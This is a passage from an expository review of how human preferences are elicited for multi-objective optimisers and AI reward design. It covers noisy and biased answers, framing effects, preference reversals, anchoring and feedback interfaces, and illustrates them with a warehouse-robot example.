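Now suppose the question describes the policies in a way that emphasises speed. The manager's true weight is still 0.50, but they pick A in seven of ten repeats. The software multiplies the odds that A is better by four for each answer favouring A and divides them by four for each answer favouring B. The four extra answers for A multiply the odds by 256, so the software assigns a 99.6 per cent probability to the wrong policy being better. With unbiased errors at the assumed rate, about two answers in ten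 would have favoured A, and the probability that A is better would have fallen to about 0.02 per cent.

The three answers against A don't reveal the bias, because a slightly careless manager who really preferred A would give the same answers. Software that estimated the error rate from the repeated questions would get 30 per cent and still assign a 96 per cent probability to the manager preferring A. Repeating the question more often would only raise that probability, whereas rewording it might expose the bias.

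The calculation also counts ten answers as ten independent pieces of evidence, but they amount to fewer if the manager remembers their previous answer and repeats it.

### Methods that model mistakes

*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) describes discarding as the dominant approach for problems such as routing and scheduling. Defresne and colleagues note that it assumes error-free answers, since contradictory ones can leave no weights. Their method instead fits weights to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. After each answer, it moves the weights in proportion to how surprising the answer was. If the current weights gave B a 90 per cent chance of winning, choosing A would move them nine times as far as choosing B. A variant refits the weights to all the answers so far.

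The simulations used 20 simulated users, who each answered 100 questions. One task was to configure a computer from parts. The table gives the average regret, which is how far the final configuration's score fell below the best possible score, as a percentage of that best score. The older way of choosing questions pairs the option that currently looks best with one that also scores well but differs from it. The newer way picks promising options whose value is still uncertain.

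| How the software updates the weights | Regret with older question choice | Regret with newer question choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sized step after every answer | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| Step only after a wrong prediction | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| Step in proportion to surprise | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| Refit to all answers | 8.6% | 2.2% |

Modelling the errors helped much more when the software also asked better questions. With the older way of choosing questions, the simplest rule did best. The choice of questions also made a large difference in a second task, planning delivery routes. The software normally drew the two options in each pair from different groups so that they would differ noticeably. When Defresne and colleagues removed this step, 98.3 per cent of the pairs contained similar options, and regret rose from 0.5 to 13.5 per cent.

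These tests favoured the method because the simulated users made mistakes according to the same Bradley–Terry formula that the software was fitting, so they rarely erred on easy questions. A person who sometimes clicks without looking will get easy questions wrong too, and those surprising answers change the weights most. The experiments also did not include a discarding method for comparison, so they don't measure how much better this one handles errors.

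*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree that respondents can read, which divides the options by thresholds such as fewer than seven near misses. To choose a threshold, the software counts the comparisons in which the winner falls on one side and the loser on the other, then subtracts those in which the sides are reversed. Contradictory answers therefore cancel out instead of making the model fail. To score the resulting groups, the software assumes that every answer contains independent random noise of the same size.

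The study compared its method with two others, using 50 artificial respondents on each test problem. Each respondent answered four rounds of questions, so a problem with four goals needed about 16 comparisons. The respondents made no errors in the main experiments. Even then, the best option each of the three methods ended with was worse than the best from an ordinary search that ignored preferences, though their options were better on average.

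| Method | Average option, four goals | Best option, four goals | Average option, five goals | Best option, five goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadt and colleagues' tree | 41% better | 7% worse | 34% better | 22% worse |
| Black-box statistical model | 48% better | 76% worse | 53% better | 109% worse |
| Older decision tree | 43% better | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse |

The searches had narrowed to a region that was nearly right but often left out the respondent's favourite. The newer tree lost less because it kept a wider range of options. It also stores a varied archive from outside the favoured region, which the software can return to if the respondent's preferences shift.

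When Quadt and colleagues added random noise to the respondents' judgements, performance generally fell, but all three methods remained "relatively robust to moderate levels of noise". The noise also changed how narrowly the software should search. With error-free answers, concentrating hard on the favoured region improved the average option by 0.21 on the study's scale and made the best option only 0.03 worse. At a noise level of 0.1, a more balanced setting improved the best option by 0.15 without making the average worse. A designer choosing how narrowly to search would need to know before the search begins how error-prone the respondent is.

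They left out three well-known methods, NEMO, IEMO/D and ERS, on the grounds that none can handle noise or inconsistency. A version of ERS appeared as recently as 2026, so some recent software still assumes consistent answers.

In earlier simulations on knapsack, scheduling and facility-location problems, a search could also succeed despite minor inconsistencies in the answers. The respondent picked the best and worst of six options at each interaction. It made surprisingly little difference whether most of the questions came early, in the middle or late. These results cover only minor inconsistencies, and a few random slips among otherwise sound answers are the easiest kind to average out.

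### Bounds as noisy answers

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a method in which respondents set bounds instead of comparing options. For each goal, the respondent sets a hard bound, which an option must meet, and a soft bound, which it should ideally meet. The software shows a few options, the respondent moves one bound, and the software updates its estimates and shows more options. It treats the new value as a noisy measurement of the bound the respondent really wants, and the move as a sign of interest in options close to the new bound.

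In the warehouse, suppose the manager sets the limit on near misses at 10, then 8, then 6. If the software started with almost no information about the limit, its estimate after three equally noisy readings would be their average, 8. That is sensible if the manager had the same limit in mind each time and stated it imprecisely. If the manager had learned that safer policies were possible without giving up much else, the right estimate would be 6. The software's uncertainty would also be the same as if the manager had said 8 three times, because the assumed amount of noise is fixed and doesn't grow when the answers disagree. If the manager leaves all the bounds unchanged, the software treats this as confirmation and reduces its uncertainty, although the manager may just be tired.

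A second component, C-MoSH, partly guards against narrowing too soon. It searches just outside the current limits for options that would do much better on another goal and shows them to the respondent.

Chen and colleagues ran ten simulated trials per problem. Each simulated respondent had an ideal option and moved the bounds towards it by fixed rules, with random noise of 0.01. For respondents who compared pairs, the simulation added noise of the same size to each option's score. With noise that small, our manager, whose true weight is 0.50, would pick A over B less than 1 per cent of the time, so the trials are much better evidence about efficiency than about inconsistency.

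Chen and colleagues compared the best option each method had shown with the best one possible, after adjusting for the time each kind of answer takes. On a cancer radiotherapy problem, Active-MoSH reached 97 per cent of the best possible, against 77 per cent for pairwise comparisons. On a structural engineering problem, both reached 97 per cent. Adding C-MoSH raised the figure to 99 per cent on both problems, but they concede that they could only guess at its effect on a respondent, which they programmed as a 5 per cent larger adjustment.

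Chen and colleagues also tried the method with people. Twenty-one online workers chose magazine covers using the full system and three alternatives. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in the result at 4.50 for the full system and 3.83 for pairwise comparisons, but they also found the full system more mentally demanding. Each worker had a written brief describing the cover the magazine wanted, so the study tested how well people could pursue a given goal, not whether their own preferences were stable. In a separate test on three past cervical cancer cases, one expert used the method to find treatment plans that scored 11 per cent above the clinically approved ones on average. With pairs or rankings, the expert's plans scored about 20 per cent below the approved ones. The researchers list the method's reliance on consistent feedback as a limitation.

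### Preferences that change during the search

If a respondent has changed their mind, averaging their old and new answers gives an objective they may never have held. *Adapting to a Realistic Decision Maker* (Campigotto and Passerini, 2010) measured how inaccurate and contradictory answers affected the results of BC-EMO, a search algorithm that learns preferences as it runs. To handle changing preferences, BC-EMO gives old answers less influence and keeps a varied set of options.

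Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, tested what to do with answers given before a respondent's preferences changed. Their problems had 4, 10 or 20 goals, and the simulated respondent at first cared about two of them. The respondent ranked five options at each of nine interactions. At the third, the researchers changed which goals mattered to the respondent, using five levels of severity that ranged from no change to a complete swap between an old goal and a new one. They ran each configuration 40 times and didn't tell the software whether or when a change had occurred.

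The simulations compared three policies. One kept every answer, one kept only the latest ranking, and one deleted the earlier answers only when it detected a change. The third policy inferred a change when the latest ranking seemed to depend on a goal that the software was not currently optimising.

Keeping only the latest ranking did worst at every level of severity, which is unsurprising because five ranked options give little information about a problem with up to 20 goals. Deleting answers only after a detected change gave the best final options, most clearly when the change was severe. During the search, however, keeping every answer appears to have worked better when nothing had changed, and the gap closed as the changes became larger.

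The detector can't distinguish a change of mind from a mistaken ranking. If a distracted person put two options in the wrong order, the software might infer that a new goal had become important and delete several rounds of good answers. Shavarani and colleagues suggest keeping the earlier answers that agree with the current preferences. This would discard less information, but it would also delete the evidence that the respondent had been inconsistent.

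### Errors that the researchers chose

The simulated respondents in these studies err only in the ways their programmers chose. Quadt and colleagues add noise that favours neither option, and Shavarani and colleagues schedule a single change of preferences. The simulations leave out errors caused by a question's wording, boredom, or a tendency to stick with the first option shown. Quadt and colleagues base some of their hidden formulas on psychological research, so that falling below a reference level counts more than rising above it. This makes the respondents' values more realistic, but their errors are still random.

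Researchers could also program a bias, as in the example where seven answers in ten favoured A. The simulation would show how much damage a bias of that size does, but the size would still be the researcher's guess. The same limit applies when researchers deliberately corrupt the labels used to train a reward model. Researchers have to observe real users to find out how strongly they anchor on a starting point.

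Simulations are more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. If a few random errors make a search fail in simulation, it will probably also fail with people, who make random errors and other kinds of mistakes. But a search may succeed in simulation only because the simulated respondent's errors averaged out.

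## Laboratory experiments on wording, method and starting point

Psychologists study which errors people make by keeping the options fixed and changing something about the question that ought not to matter. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews this work and names two assumptions it tests. Description invariance means that people rank the same options in the same order however the question describes them. Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order. A search for an objective relies on both, because someone has to word the questions and decide what kind of answer to ask for.

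### Two descriptions of one disease

The best-known test of description invariance is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same as in the other version.

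A framing effect is a change of preference caused by describing the same options differently. Large studies have replicated this one. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with over 6,000 people in 36 groups and found a shift in the same direction, about half as large as the original.

The two descriptions may not be equivalent. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the first programme better in that version. The effect disappeared in his experiments when the wording specified exact numbers, though other researchers have found it with unambiguous wording. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes his work with Tversky as a study of thoughts and preferences that come to mind quickly, without much reflection. The disease problem is therefore better evidence about hasty answers than about considered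 ones, but a respondent who has to compare dozens of robot policies in one sitting may well answer hastily.

### Choosing and pricing

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other, which violates procedure invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this before they tested for it. Their earlier work had suggested that people choose between gambles mainly by the probabilities but price them mainly by the amounts of money, so they made pairs in which the probabilities favoured one bet and the amounts favoured the other. A typical pair had a likely bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The likely bet is worth $3.95 on average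 and the long shot $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the likely bet about half the time. But 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet.

These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version with real money and a roulette wheel. The 14 students answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six reversed every time they had chosen the likely bet, and five did so some of the time. Reversals were less common in a third version, where students stated the highest price they would pay for a bet, because they overpriced the long shots much less as buyers than as sellers.

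Careless answers would also produce some reversals. To test whether carelessness alone could explain the results, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a student truly prefers the likely bet with probability p, misreports this preference with probability r when choosing, and misreports it with probability s when pricing. The chance of choosing the likely bet but pricing the long shot higher is then

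p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

and the chance of the opposite reversal is

pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

Fitting this model to the first experiment would require p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, when p is 0.5. At that value the two formulas are equal, so the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common, but the predicted kind made up 42.5 per cent of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1 per cent. The students weren't indifferent between the bets, since those who reversed rated their choices as strongly as those who were consistent.

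In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe an extended replication in a Las Vegas casino, where experienced gamblers did the same. For one pair of bets, each worth nine chips on average, players chose the two about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Those who had chosen the likely bet still priced the long shot higher 87 per cent of the time, so a player's choice was almost no help in predicting which bet that player would price higher.

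Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while prices for the likely bets were within 7 cents of their value. Slovic describes a later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that tested whether people's underlying preferences were circular. Only 10 per cent of the reversals involved such a cycle. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

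One explanation is that people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as the answer. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money, and they fell from 41 to 24 per cent when researchers used prizes such as cinema passes and dinners. Reversals should also occur without gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher cash value on the later one. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that the method changed the order in which people ranked gambles, but their data fitted a different theory, in which people combine the same information differently depending on the method. Both sets of results show that the type of answer requested can change the ranking, and this matters more for designing questions than which explanation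 is right.

### Choosing and matching

Designers of AI systems rarely ask people to price a gamble, but they often ask for an exchange rate between two goals. In a matching question, the respondent fills in a missing number to make two options equally good.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. One problem described two road-safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. The first would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67 per cent picked the first, which saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in. Someone who gave $40 million as the matching cost of the first programme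 would find $55 million too much, and so would prefer the second. Inferred this way, only 4 per cent of the matching group preferred the first programme.

People favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose than when they match, that is, adjust options to make them equal. This is called the prominence effect. In earlier experiments, Slovic had asked people to match pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy. When the same people later chose between the options they had made equal, their choices were not random. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic suggests that people choose in ways that are easy to explain and justify to themselves and others. "It saves more lives" is an easy reason to give. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* instead proposes that people rely more on the most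 important attribute when choosing because a choice requires them to tell the options apart. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, ratings fall between choice and matching, so a designer can't assume that ratings and comparisons of AI outputs are interchangeable.

Suppose the warehouse manager considers safety more important than speed. The manager is asked to choose between policy A (60 deliveries and 12 near misses) and policy C (45 and 2), and picks C, which implies a weight on speed below 0.50. But when asked how many deliveries C would need to be as good as A, the manager says 50. This answer values each near miss at one delivery an hour, which corresponds to a weight of 0.60 and selects A.

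It isn't obvious which answer to use. When choosing between policies, the manager may give too little attention to how much each one gains or loses, while a matching question may lead the manager to treat a safety goal as an arithmetic problem. The disagreement at least shows that the manager's weight is not settled, which a designer who asked in only one way would not learn.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

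In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether a meaningless number could influence what people would pay. They showed 55 students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy the product. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

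The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. A starting number, or anchor, influences the first answer, and people then keep their later answers consistent with that one. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the paper's experiments, on payment for listening to unpleasant noises, they found an effect about half as large, and it was not statistically significant. But a coherence check would not detect this kind of effect, whatever its size, because a manager who answers every question in line with a suggested weight never contradicts themselves.

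Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, found something similar in a standard method of decision analysis. A value function shows how much each level of a single goal is worth, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The earlier scores for the robot used straight-line value functions, so moving halfway along the range gave half the benefit. Instead of assuming this, analysts often ask which level gives half the benefit. If rents run from 700 to 1,500 euros, for example, they look for the rent at which a drop from 1,500 to that rent is worth as much as a further drop to 700.

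The analyst usually suggests a rent to start from. Sun and colleagues assigned 320 people in six European countries to five groups, four of which saw two suggested rents before giving their own. The table gives the halfway point as a fraction of the distance from the lowest rent to the highest, so 0.50 is the middle of the range.

| Suggested rents, in euros | Average halfway point | Average value of a test flat |
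|---|---|---|
| 860, then 1,020 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 860, then 1,340 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1,340, then 860 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1,340, then 1,180 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Scaled to the full range of rents, the gap between 0.42 and 0.49 is 56 euros a month. The effect on commuting distance was smaller, with averages of 0.40 after low suggestions and 0.45 after high ones.

The procedure's consistency check, which tests whether the two middle quarters of the value scale are worth the same, doesn't detect this kind of bias. Someone whose first answer is too high can pass by placing the other points to match. Sun and colleagues point out that people can be consistent within each value function and still produce a different one from each starting point.

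They conclude that analysts can reduce the bias by suggesting no rent at all or by suggesting one from each end of the range. The results only partly support this, because high suggestions moved people's answers but low ones produced almost the same halfway point as no suggestion.

Before the suggestions, each participant had described three flats that they considered equally good, including the test flat. The weights were arranged so that the other two had a value of 0.50, so a value function that matched the participant's earlier judgement would also give the test flat 0.50. The group with low suggestions came closest to this value. Avoiding suggestions may therefore make answers depend less on the analyst without bringing them closer to what the respondent said earlier. The procedure was also difficult. Of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire, Sun and colleagues excluded 84 who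 gave rents or distances outside the permitted range or gave the same number three times.

### Ranges, splits and reference goals

Trade-off weights can also be biased because people tend to state them as measures of general importance, regardless of the range of outcomes. In an experiment published in 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber varied the range, and participants adjusted their weights too little.

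As before, adding a policy that nobody should pick can change the result in the warehouse by widening the range of near misses. Suppose the engineers add policy D, which is slower and less safe than policy A, and keep equal weights on speed and safety.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Near misses per 1,000 hours | Score before adding D | Score after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
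| B | 52 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| C | 45 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 58 | 22 | – | 0.43 |

A now wins with the same equal weights. Before D was added, each near miss counted as much as 1.5 deliveries an hour under these weights, but now it counts as much as only 0.75. To keep the original exchange rate, the manager would have to reduce the weight on speed from 0.50 to 0.33. B now wins only if that weight is between 0.30 and 0.36, so a manager who makes half the adjustment, to 0.42, still gets A.

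Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that people adjusted their weights to the range most when they made explicit trade-offs and least when they rated importance directly. Asking how many deliveries the manager would give up to avoid one near miss removes the need to rescale, though the answer would still be subject to the biases of matching.

A goal can also gain weight when someone divides it into parts. In 1988, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported that people gave more total weight to goals described in more detail. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), as summarised by Sun and colleagues, suggest that people start by weighting every item on a list equally and then don't adjust enough.

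Suppose the engineers go back to the original three policies and divide near misses into those involving people and those involving shelves. If every policy has the same scaled score on both parts, the manager still faces the same decision. But equal weights on the three items give speed a weight of only 0.33, which selects C. The manager would have to move that weight more than three-quarters of the way back towards 0.50 before B won again. If the engineers had both added D and split safety, equal weights would have given speed exactly the 0.33 it needed, but only because two errors happened to cancel.

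Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested whether weights also depend on which goal serves as the reference. They asked 336 people to trade off rent, commuting distance and distance to a shopping centre. In the first procedure, participants said how much improvement in their most important goal would be worth as much as a full improvement, from worst to best, in each of the others. In the second, they said how much improvement in each of the other goals would be worth as much as a full improvement in their least important goal. Consistent answers would give the same weights under both procedures, but the goal of middle importance had an average weight of 0.272 under the first and 0.331 under the second.

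Sun and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the worst level. If people adjusting rent start there and stop too soon, they will say that a small improvement in rent is worth a full improvement in commuting, which makes commuting look unimportant. When they adjust commuting instead, stopping too soon makes it look important, because they will say that a small improvement in commuting is worth a full improvement in shopping distance.

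Random error could produce much of the same gap, because equal errors upward and downward change the calculated weights by different amounts. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, and their answers about the middle goal are too high by 0.2 on the value scale half the time and too low by 0.2 the other half. Even without anchoring, the middle weight would average about 0.30 under the first procedure and 0.35 under the second. Averaging the weights over more people would not remove this error.

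Sun and colleagues recommend combining both procedures, which gave the middle goal a weight of 0.299. That is a reasonable compromise, but nobody knows people's true weights, so it isn't evidence that 0.299 is closer to what they want.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

These experiments leave open whether people have stable preferences that poor questions distort, or whether there is often no preference until someone asks. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the second view, which he illustrates with a story Tversky and Thaler tell about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, whose position Slovic favors, says they are nothing until he calls them. Payne, Bettman and Johnson reach a similar conclusion from research on how people decide. They argue that people choose among several decision strategies based on the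 task and the effort required, so a change in the task can change the preference.

Charles Plott proposed the opposite view in 1996, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people may at first answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar, but that with practice, feedback and real incentives they find out what they want, and their choices become stable. On this account, the experiments mostly recorded people's first attempts.

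Plott had already tried to explain away preference reversals. In 1979, he and David Grether listed thirteen possible faults in the psychologists' experiments, including weak incentives, no option to express indifference, and the possibility that participants behave differently when the experimenters are psychologists. They ran new experiments to address these faults, and the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participants, but many people still reversed, so incentives alone evidently don't eliminate reversals.

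Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated reversals. According to Slovic, they used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An inconsistent person can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the likely bet at $4, but prefers the likely bet when choosing. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, exchange it for the likely bet, buy that back for $4, and make a $2 profit each time they repeat these trades.

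In a field experiment published in 2003, John List gave people at trading-card shows one of two collectible items at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If the item they received had no effect on which one they preferred, about half should have accepted. Ordinary visitors traded much less often, but close to half of professional dealers traded, and visitors with a lot of trading experience behaved more like the dealers. This might be because people who care less about what they already own are more likely to become dealers. List addressed this possibility in later work by giving randomly selected people trading experience, which also reduced their reluctance to exchange.

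These results show that preferences can become more stable, but it is less clear that people discovered them. The trader in the example profits only from contradictions, so a person could stop losing money either by lowering the price of the long shot or by starting to choose it, even if that change was a mistake. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had bet real money, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the experimenter showed them how they could lose money. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. The nine who changed became more consistent, but only after an experimenter kept asking them to. They may have discovered a preference or constructed one to end the interview.

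Feedback is better evidence of discovery when it comes from the outcome itself. A card dealer who makes a bad exchange is left with a card they don't want or can't sell, and can do better next time. Stable preferences that are worth acting on therefore seem most likely when a person faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, soon experiences the result of each choice, and suffers the consequences of a poor one. Often none of these conditions holds for a person choosing an objective for an AI system. The warehouse manager may set the weight only once, may wait months to learn what 12 near misses per 1,000 hours is like, and is unlikely to be one of the people the robot nearly hits.

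## Experiments with people who steer an optimiser or design a reward function

Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, a person who searches with software learns what options exist, which can give them a good reason to change their answers. But their answers can also change because of the order in which the software shows the options, and researchers can rarely tell from a session log which happened.

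Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving groups of people the same options but different starting points or interfaces, so that any systematic difference between the groups comes from the procedure. They can also tell people what goal to pursue, which rules out a change of mind as the reason for failing to reach it.

### Starting points and paths

In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), Buchanan and Corner tested whether the starting point of a search affects people's final choices. Participants used two methods on a problem with three goals and a continuous range of options. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, the software finds the best option for some set of weights on the goals, offers a few trade-offs from that option, and uses each acceptance or refusal to rule out other weights. In free search, the person can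 move through the options in any direction. The starting point influenced final choices in the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in free search.

Buchanan and Corner suggest that anchoring depends on how the method is structured. This is plausible because the Zionts–Wallenius method resembles the discarding rule, in which an early answer permanently removes part of the range, while someone searching freely can always go back. An effect that isn't significant may still exist, however. The starting point does not change which options are feasible, so its influence on the final choice comes from the procedure. People who start in different places may also learn about different options, but in that case the starting point has determined what they learn.

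Free search can also produce inconsistent choices. In a 1990 experiment by Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius, management students used a visual search program on two realistic decision problems. Their choices were persistently circular, yet they settled on a preferred option surprisingly quickly. The researchers suggested, among other explanations, that people dislike losses relative to the option in front of them and stop once an option seems good enough.

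Dislike of losses could produce both patterns. Suppose the manager values avoiding one near miss at 1.5 deliveries an hour, but counts any loss at one and a half times its usual value. Starting from policy A, a move to B avoids six near misses, worth nine deliveries, but loses eight deliveries, which feel like 12, so the manager stays at A. Starting from B, a move to A gains eight deliveries, but the six extra near misses feel like losing 13.5, so the manager stays at B. Either search ends at once, so quick agreement is weak evidence that someone has found what they want. Circular choices do not prove a mistake either, because a person may complete a cycle after learning something halfway through a session. Korhonen and colleagues found the cycles so persistent that such learning was unlikely to explain all of them.

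In *Path dependence and biases in the Even Swaps method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) studied a method in which there was less to learn. Even Swaps simplifies a choice by making options equal on one goal after another. At each step, the person changes one feature of an option and says what change in another feature would compensate for it. In an invented example with policies A and C, the manager could either make A as safe as C or make C as risky as A. The manager's true exchange rate is again 1.5 deliveries for each near miss, and the two policies are equally good, so the compensating change should be 15 deliveries in either case.

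| Path | Question | Answer | Final comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make A as safe as C | How many deliveries would you give up to cut A's near misses from 12 to 2? | 12 | 48 against 45 | A |
| Make C as risky as A | How many extra deliveries would make up for raising C's near misses from 2 to 12? | 18 | 63 against 60 | C |

Someone who dislikes losses will give up too little and demand too much. Each answer is therefore wrong by only three deliveries, but that is enough to make the choice depend on the path. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen found that different paths led people to systematically different choices. They traced this to loss aversion and to the extra weight people give a goal when they state their answer in its units, and found that these biases could build up over successive swaps. People using the method see every option before they begin, so they learn nothing about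 feasibility from the path. This makes the differences much better evidence of a procedural effect than circular choices are. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen suggest arranging the swaps so that the biases cancel. In the example, averaging 12 and 18 recovers the correct answer.

### A loop that would not settle

*The Human in the Infinite Loop* (Ou, Buschek and colleagues, 2022) describes software for simplifying 3D models. The software generated several variants of a model, an artist rated them, and it used the ratings to choose settings for the next set. The loop was supposed to end with a model with as few faces as possible that kept most of its original appearance. Two artists used a prototype in their daily work for three months, but the loop often failed to reach a satisfactory result.

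The researchers then ran a laboratory study with 20 people. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, they conclude that preference-based optimisation had no way to handle contradictory judgements, and that the options it produced influenced people's later judgements. They attribute this influence to loss aversion and mental shortcuts.

Such a loop can fail even when the artist is reasonable. An artist might give a variant 7 out of 10 in the first round, see several better ones, and later give an almost identical variant 5. These ratings contradict each other if the optimiser treats them as measurements on a fixed scale, but the artist may simply have learned that better models are possible and raised their standards. Showing the early variant beside a later one would help to distinguish raised standards from inconsistent preferences, because a change of scale should not change how the artist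 ranks the two. The researchers instead used theories of judgement to interpret interaction data and users' comments. Their evidence makes a procedural effect plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the change in ratings was due to learning.

### Six ways of giving feedback

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the same group (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of asking people for their opinions. They ran the experiment with 360 people, wrote it up in 2022 and released it in 2026. Half the participants shortened news articles while trying to preserve the meaning, and half adjusted the colours of photographs to their own taste. In both tasks, an optimiser chose the settings and the participants judged the results. The text summariser is old by current standards, but the experiment is mainly about how people answer.

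Each participant used one of six interfaces:

- rating one result on a slider
- choosing between two results, with ties allowed
- rating several results on separate sliders
- ranking several results without ties
- ranking several results with ties allowed
- placing several results in ordered boxes with labels running from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties and gaps allowed

The last is a hybrid of rating and ranking. All six let participants say "I don't know". The first four rounds used settings spread across the available range, and the optimiser selected the settings after that. Participants could stop when satisfied or continue for up to 20 rounds.

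Rating one result at a time took the most rounds in both tasks. Choosing between two results took the least time per round, while judging several took longer per round but not per result. Ou and colleagues also compared how highly participants appeared to value the results during the session, using participants' ratings for the slider interfaces and the optimiser's inferred values for choices and rankings. The table gives each interface's estimated difference from the hybrid, in the study's units.

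| Interface | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one | 0.078 lower | 0.123 lower |
| Choose between two | 0.229 higher | 0.170 lower |
| Rate several | 0.042 lower (not significant) | 0.183 lower |
| Rank several, no ties | 0.007 lower (not significant) | 0.061 lower |
| Rank several, ties allowed | 0.024 lower (not significant) | 0.062 lower |

They conclude that the hybrid interface beat all the others in both tasks. Their estimates support this for images but not for text, where the two-option interface did better than the hybrid and the two ranking interfaces did about as well as it. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the hybrid and the two-option interface in either task.

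Even the image result is hard to interpret. People may place a picture under "excellent" more readily than they would move a slider to the same value, and the values inferred from rankings depend on the optimiser's model. The interfaces also used different optimisers, although the researchers checked beforehand that they performed equally well. A better test would have shown new participants the final results from different interfaces side by side. In the text task, the summaries became shorter over a session, but their overlap with a human-written summary did not improve.

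The interface also changed what people said about their uncertainty. In the text task, people who had to rank without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank results equally. With images, the difference was about twofold and not significant. Some people who answered "I don't know" probably had a clear view that two summaries were equally good. A designer who forbids ties therefore can't assume that "I don't know" means uncertainty. Confusing the two would not have affected the search in this experiment, because the optimisers for choices and rankings discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers.

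Separate groups used the interfaces on the same articles and photographs, so the experiment can detect effects of the interface. It can't show whether a particular person who changed their ratings had learned something about what the optimiser could do. The researchers also excluded 275 of the 635 participants, for reasons such as answering too fast or giving inconsistent personal details, so the remaining answers are probably more careful than those a deployed system would receive.

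### Rewards tuned by hand

Reward designers get feedback more slowly, since they usually have to train an agent before they can judge a change. Knox and colleagues found that the teams behind eight driving projects had all tuned their rewards by trial and error. The teams did not distinguish changes that came from a better idea of good driving from changes that merely helped one algorithm learn, so we can't tell from the survey how much the designers' preferences changed.

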